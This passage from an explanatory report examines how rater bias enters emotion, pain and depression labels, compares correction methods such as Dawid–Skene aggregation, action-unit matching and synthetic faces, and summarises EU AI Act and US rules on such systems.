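The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, is designed for categorical labels. It takes the majority vote as the initial label and uses it to estimate how often each rater misses pain or reports pain that isn't there. It then updates the labels, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats the process with the new labels until the results stabilize.

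Suppose that 20% of clips show pain and that two raters say "no pain" about a clip while a third says "pain". The two who say "no pain" usually miss 60% of painful clips, the third misses only 20%, and all three raise false alarms on 5% of the others. The model compares two products:

- Pain: 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.058
- No pain: 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.036

The chance of pain is 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.036), or about 61%, so the model overrules the majority.

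Dawid–Skene assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it can fail badly when most of them share a bias. If five of the six raters overlook pain in stoic patients, the majority label for these patients is "no pain." The sixth rater, who is right, then appears to raise false alarms, and the model gives that person's answers less weight.

It also needs a lot of data when there are many categories. With seven emotions, each rater has 42 error rates, so six raters have 252, but the plan above produces only 180 ratings before the repeats. With just "pain" and "no pain", the six raters have 12 error rates in total, which is manageable.

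A third approach is to train a model to predict each rater's answer separately, as Fournier and colleagues did with their six students. The team can then see which patients have conflicting predicted ratings, or change the weight given to each rater without collecting new labels. But each rater in the plan would provide training examples from only 30 patients. The model can also only imitate people who were on the panel, so if none of them recognises pain in a stoic face, its predictions will miss that pain too.

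Predicting where raters will disagree could help a team decide which recordings need more raters. Du and Hoste raised the accuracy of such predictions from 41.7% to 51.6% on a large collection of English sentences labelled for sentiment. These predictions are still a weak guide, and they would miss clips where all the raters agree on the wrong label.

### Matching faces by muscle movement during training

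Once the labels are final, developers can still change what a model learns from them. Chen and Joo trained a model to treat faces with the same muscle movements alike, even when their labels differed. They preferred this to changing the labels, partly because training on altered labels might cause legal problems.

Their method takes three pictures at a time. Two show the same action units, for example a man and a woman who both have raised cheeks and raised lip corners, and the third shows different ones. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and training adds a penalty:

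penalty = max(0, d² (same movements) − d² (different movements) + α)

d is the distance between two of these lists, and α is a safety margin. If the squared distance is 0.9 between the two similar faces and 0.7 between the different ones, and α is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4. The model can reduce it by moving the two smiling faces closer together or the third face further away. The setting λ determines how much this penalty counts compared with matching the labels.

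Chen and Joo compared their method with four standard ones. Each figure in the table is the share of women the model labeled "happy" minus the share of men it labeled "happy", in percentage points. The test used posed photographs in which the true shares were equal. The number after ± is the spread over repeated training runs.

| Training method | ResNet-50, 20,000 images | MobileNetV2, 8,000 images |
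|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.9 ± 3.5 | 7.9 ± 0.9 |
| Uniform confusion | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 8.5 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient projection | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 7.0 ± 3.6 |
| Domain discriminative | 7.6 ± 2.4 | 6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Domain independent | 2.9 ± 1.5 | 6.2 ± 3.5 |
| Matching by action units | 0.6 ± 2.0 | 2.8 ± 2.9 |

On the larger network, matching by action units cut the gap from 0.059 to 0.006, while the domain discriminative method raised it to 0.076. We can't conclude that the domain discriminative method makes bias worse, because that increase is well within the variation between runs and the method reduced the gap slightly on the smaller network. The reduction from matching by action units is more convincing because it was large on both networks. But each average comes from only five runs, and these figures don't show whether the correction made the model less accurate.

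Uniform confusion and gradient projection are meant to remove information about sex from what the model has learned. This helps if the model is using sex as a shortcut, but training on biased labels still rewards it for giving similar faces different labels. Matching by action units addresses this problem more directly.

The method works only if the action units are free of bias, and both ageing and skin tone can distort them. It also can't help with labels derived from action units, such as the PSPI. And because it makes the model give the same score to faces with the same action units, a patient in severe pain who shows little of it will still get a low score.

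### Averaging the labels of edited photographs

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan used their edited photographs to correct labels as well as measure bias. If raters gave a face a PSPI score of 14 with lighter skin and 12 with darker skin, they labelled both versions 13. They trained a model on 360 of the 400 pictures and tested it on the other 40, repeating this with five different splits. They measured how much the model's predictions changed when only the skin tone did, and how far its scores were from those of a pain doctor in China.

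| Training | Prediction gap between skin tones | Typical error against the doctor's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1.291% | 3.6 points |
| Averaged labels | 0.971% | 3.4 points |
| Original labels, with race, age and sex as inputs | 13.449% | 2.8 points |
| Averaged labels, with race, age and sex as inputs | 3.057% | 2.8 points |

Averaging reduced the gap by 0.32 percentage points, about 25% of the original. The paper reports a 33% improvement because it divides by the new gap instead of the old one. Although the raters' own scores had differed by about 10%, the gap was small even before averaging because the model wasn't told the person's race and so had picked up little of the raters' bias.

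Adding race, age and sex made the gap about ten times as large. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan had hoped the model would use this information to correct itself. But nothing in its training rewarded fairness, so it could learn that "White" went with higher scores. A developer choosing by error alone would have picked one of the two models with these inputs, and both had larger gaps than the original. The lower error isn't strong evidence of better pain assessment, because one doctor supplied all the test labels and may have shared some of the raters' habits.

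Averaging also doesn't show which of the two scores was right. If the true score in the example is 14, labeling both versions 13 treats them equally but underrates both. The method doubles the number of pictures that need ratings, and patients may not want anyone to edit their faces.

### Balancing or subtracting sex

Other corrections address a link between sex and diagnosis in the training data. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* compared three of them on DAIC-WOZ recordings. Sub-sampling balances the groups as Bailey and Plumbley did, here with 19 people in each. Augmentation creates artificial examples by blending the voice features of two people from the same group. Counterfactual inference trains a second model that is given only the person's sex, then removes that model's influence from the final prediction.

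The paper gives summary scores, but it is possible to work out the counts for one of its two models:

| Correction | Depressed women detected (of 7) | Depressed men detected (of 7) | False alarms, women (of 17) | False alarms, men (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Sub-sampling | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Augmentation | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Counterfactual inference | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

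With counterfactual inference, the model detected as many depressed people as it did without correction, but two more men and two fewer women. The ratio of women's to men's flagging rates fell from 2.6 to 0.72, so the model flagged men at a higher rate than women. Sub-sampling produced equal results for the sexes, with only one fewer depressed person detected in total. The paper presents counterfactual inference as the best balance, but with only seven depressed people of each sex, these results can't establish which correction is best.

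All three also take the PHQ-8 labels as correct, so none of them can help men who under-report their depression.

### Learning from unlabelled data and new settings

The survey by Liu and colleagues proposes self-supervised learning and domain adaptation as remedies for scarce and biased emotion labels. In self-supervised learning, a model first learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting a hidden part of the audio. Developers then train it further on a smaller labelled set. Domain adaptation adjusts a model from one setting, such as a hospital in another country, to work in a new one. The survey presents no test of whether either method makes predictions fairer.

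Self-supervised learning could help indirectly by reducing the number of labeled patients a model needs. A team that needs labels for 60 patients instead of 600 can have more raters label each patient. But the model still learns what "pain" or "depressed" means from those labels, so it also learns any bias the raters share.

Recent results also show that a first stage of training without emotion labels doesn't guarantee fairness. Wav2Vec 2.0, which first learns from unlabelled speech, relied heavily on recognising speakers in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues. CLIP, which first learns from web pictures and their captions, was one of the least fair models in Faces of Fairness. Neither study compared the same model with and without this first stage, so they don't show that it causes unfairness.

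The case for domain adaptation is that models often fail in new settings, as those in Context Matters did, but that study didn't test adaptation. Chen and Joo's comparison is the closest test of whether adaptation improves fairness. Many of the standard methods it covered grew out of domain adaptation, and none of the four removed the gap.

Domain adaptation can also introduce errors. Many methods train the model to represent data from two settings as similarly as possible. If patients in one hospital really are in more pain, this can erase part of that difference. And if the only labels come from the original hospital, the adapted model still reproduces its raters' habits at the new one.

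### Synthetic patients

Computer-generated faces can fill gaps in a dataset without exposing real patients. The *SynPAIN* team created its images and a few videos for less than $800. To see whether the synthetic data improved a real system, the team added 2,895 synthetic older people to PwCT's training data, which had 225,834 real images, and tested the model on videos of 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia.

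| Measure and group | Real images only | With synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, everyone | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| AUROC, people with dementia | 0.787 | 0.778 |
| AUROC, people without dementia | 0.763 | 0.779 |
| Average precision, everyone | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Average precision, people with dementia | 0.396 | 0.419 |
| Average precision, people without dementia | 0.293 | 0.319 |

The overall change in AUROC was not statistically significant, but the overall increase in average precision was. Average precision measures how many of the frames that the model ranks as most painful really show pain. Random guesses would score about 0.125, since 12.5% of the frames showed pain. The synthetic faces therefore helped a little, but less clearly for people with dementia, the patients the system is mainly meant for. The published comparison doesn't break these results down by race or sex, so it isn't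 evidence that the added faces made the model fairer.

Synthetic faces can also serve as a test set. On *SynPAIN*, the PwCT model had an AUROC of 0.749 for women and 0.670 for men, and 0.729 for younger faces and 0.663 for older ones. The age gap appeared even though the model could compare each face with a neutral picture of the same person. In an earlier, smaller test on real people, results were similar for men and women. The gap between women and men on *SynPAIN* may be a real weakness that the earlier test missed, or the image generator may have made pain more visible on women's faces.

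Using a generator introduces other biases. The team's prompts used 43 nationalities for White people but only nine for East Asian people. Within the same racial group, 2.0% to 5.7% of pairs of women looked very alike, compared with 0.3% to 1.9% of pairs of men. Each label comes from the prompt, such as "in pain", so synthetic patients need no rater, but their labels don't reflect anything a real person felt. If the generator learned from web pictures how each group is supposed to look in pain, it could reproduce the stereotypes that the team wanted to avoid.

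### What a dataset's documentation should include

Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga call for a standard, possibly mandatory, way to document who is in a dataset, and for tests on diverse groups of people, similar to clinical trials. They want developers to consider the people who rate emotions as well as those who show them. They also warn that a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model.

For patient data, a useful record would cover at least the following:

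| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Patients | Age, sex, self-described race or ethnicity, language, occupation, diagnosis and medicines |
| Recruitment | Where patients came from, who was ineligible, and how many recordings were dropped from each group |
| Raters | Age, sex, race or ethnicity, profession, years of experience and training |
| Each rating | A code for the rater, the date, the order of the clips, and what the rater knew about the patient |
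| Merged label | The rule for combining ratings, how ties were settled, and agreement within each patient group |
| Self-report | The exact question, the period it covers, and when the patient answered |

The rater codes matter most for later corrections, because severity models can't work without them. These codes can link each rater's ratings without revealing names. Still, in a panel of six, "male physician, aged 58" may be enough to identify someone. Du and Hoste avoided using raters' demographics to predict disagreement, partly to protect privacy. A team could publish broad categories and share the details only with approved researchers, provided the raters agree.

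### European law

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. A program that reads only transcripts would usually fall outside this definition. A program that detects pain would too, because the Act's preamble treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a hospital that assesses its patients' mood, but it could cover one that monitors its nurses' mood. A permitted emotion recognition system still counts as "high-risk" and has to meet the requirements for such systems. Pain detectors can also be high-risk if they are medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

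Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act explicitly includes annotation and labelling among the practices they must manage. It doesn't set a required number of raters or a maximum gap between groups.

In 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not delay the duty to tell people when emotion recognition is in use, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

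| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the duty to examine data for bias doesn't yet apply to either kind of high-risk system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Systems built purely for scientific research are exempt, so a university can still release a dataset without rater codes. A company that later builds a medical product on that dataset may be unable to properly examine it for bias.

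Testing for bias often requires sensitive information such as race or health, which EU privacy law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments to the Act widen the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. This doesn't help developers if nobody recorded the information.

### US rules

The United States has no equivalent law on emotion recognition. The Food and Drug Administration generally regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some tools that support clinicians' decisions from that category, but only if they do not analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can review the reasons for their recommendations themselves. A system that estimates pain from video would probably fail the first condition, while one that summarises a written interview for a psychiatrist might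 meet both.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers of AI devices explain how they established the correct answers in their data and report performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. These recommendations aren't binding, but a company that ignores them may have a harder time showing that its device is safe and effective.

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare, also gives hospitals duties over the tools they use to support decisions about patients. From May 2025 it required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This requirement would cover the model that Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan gave each person's race, but it might miss a model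 that takes only face images as input and has learned a bias from its labels. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to a hospital that uses such a model.
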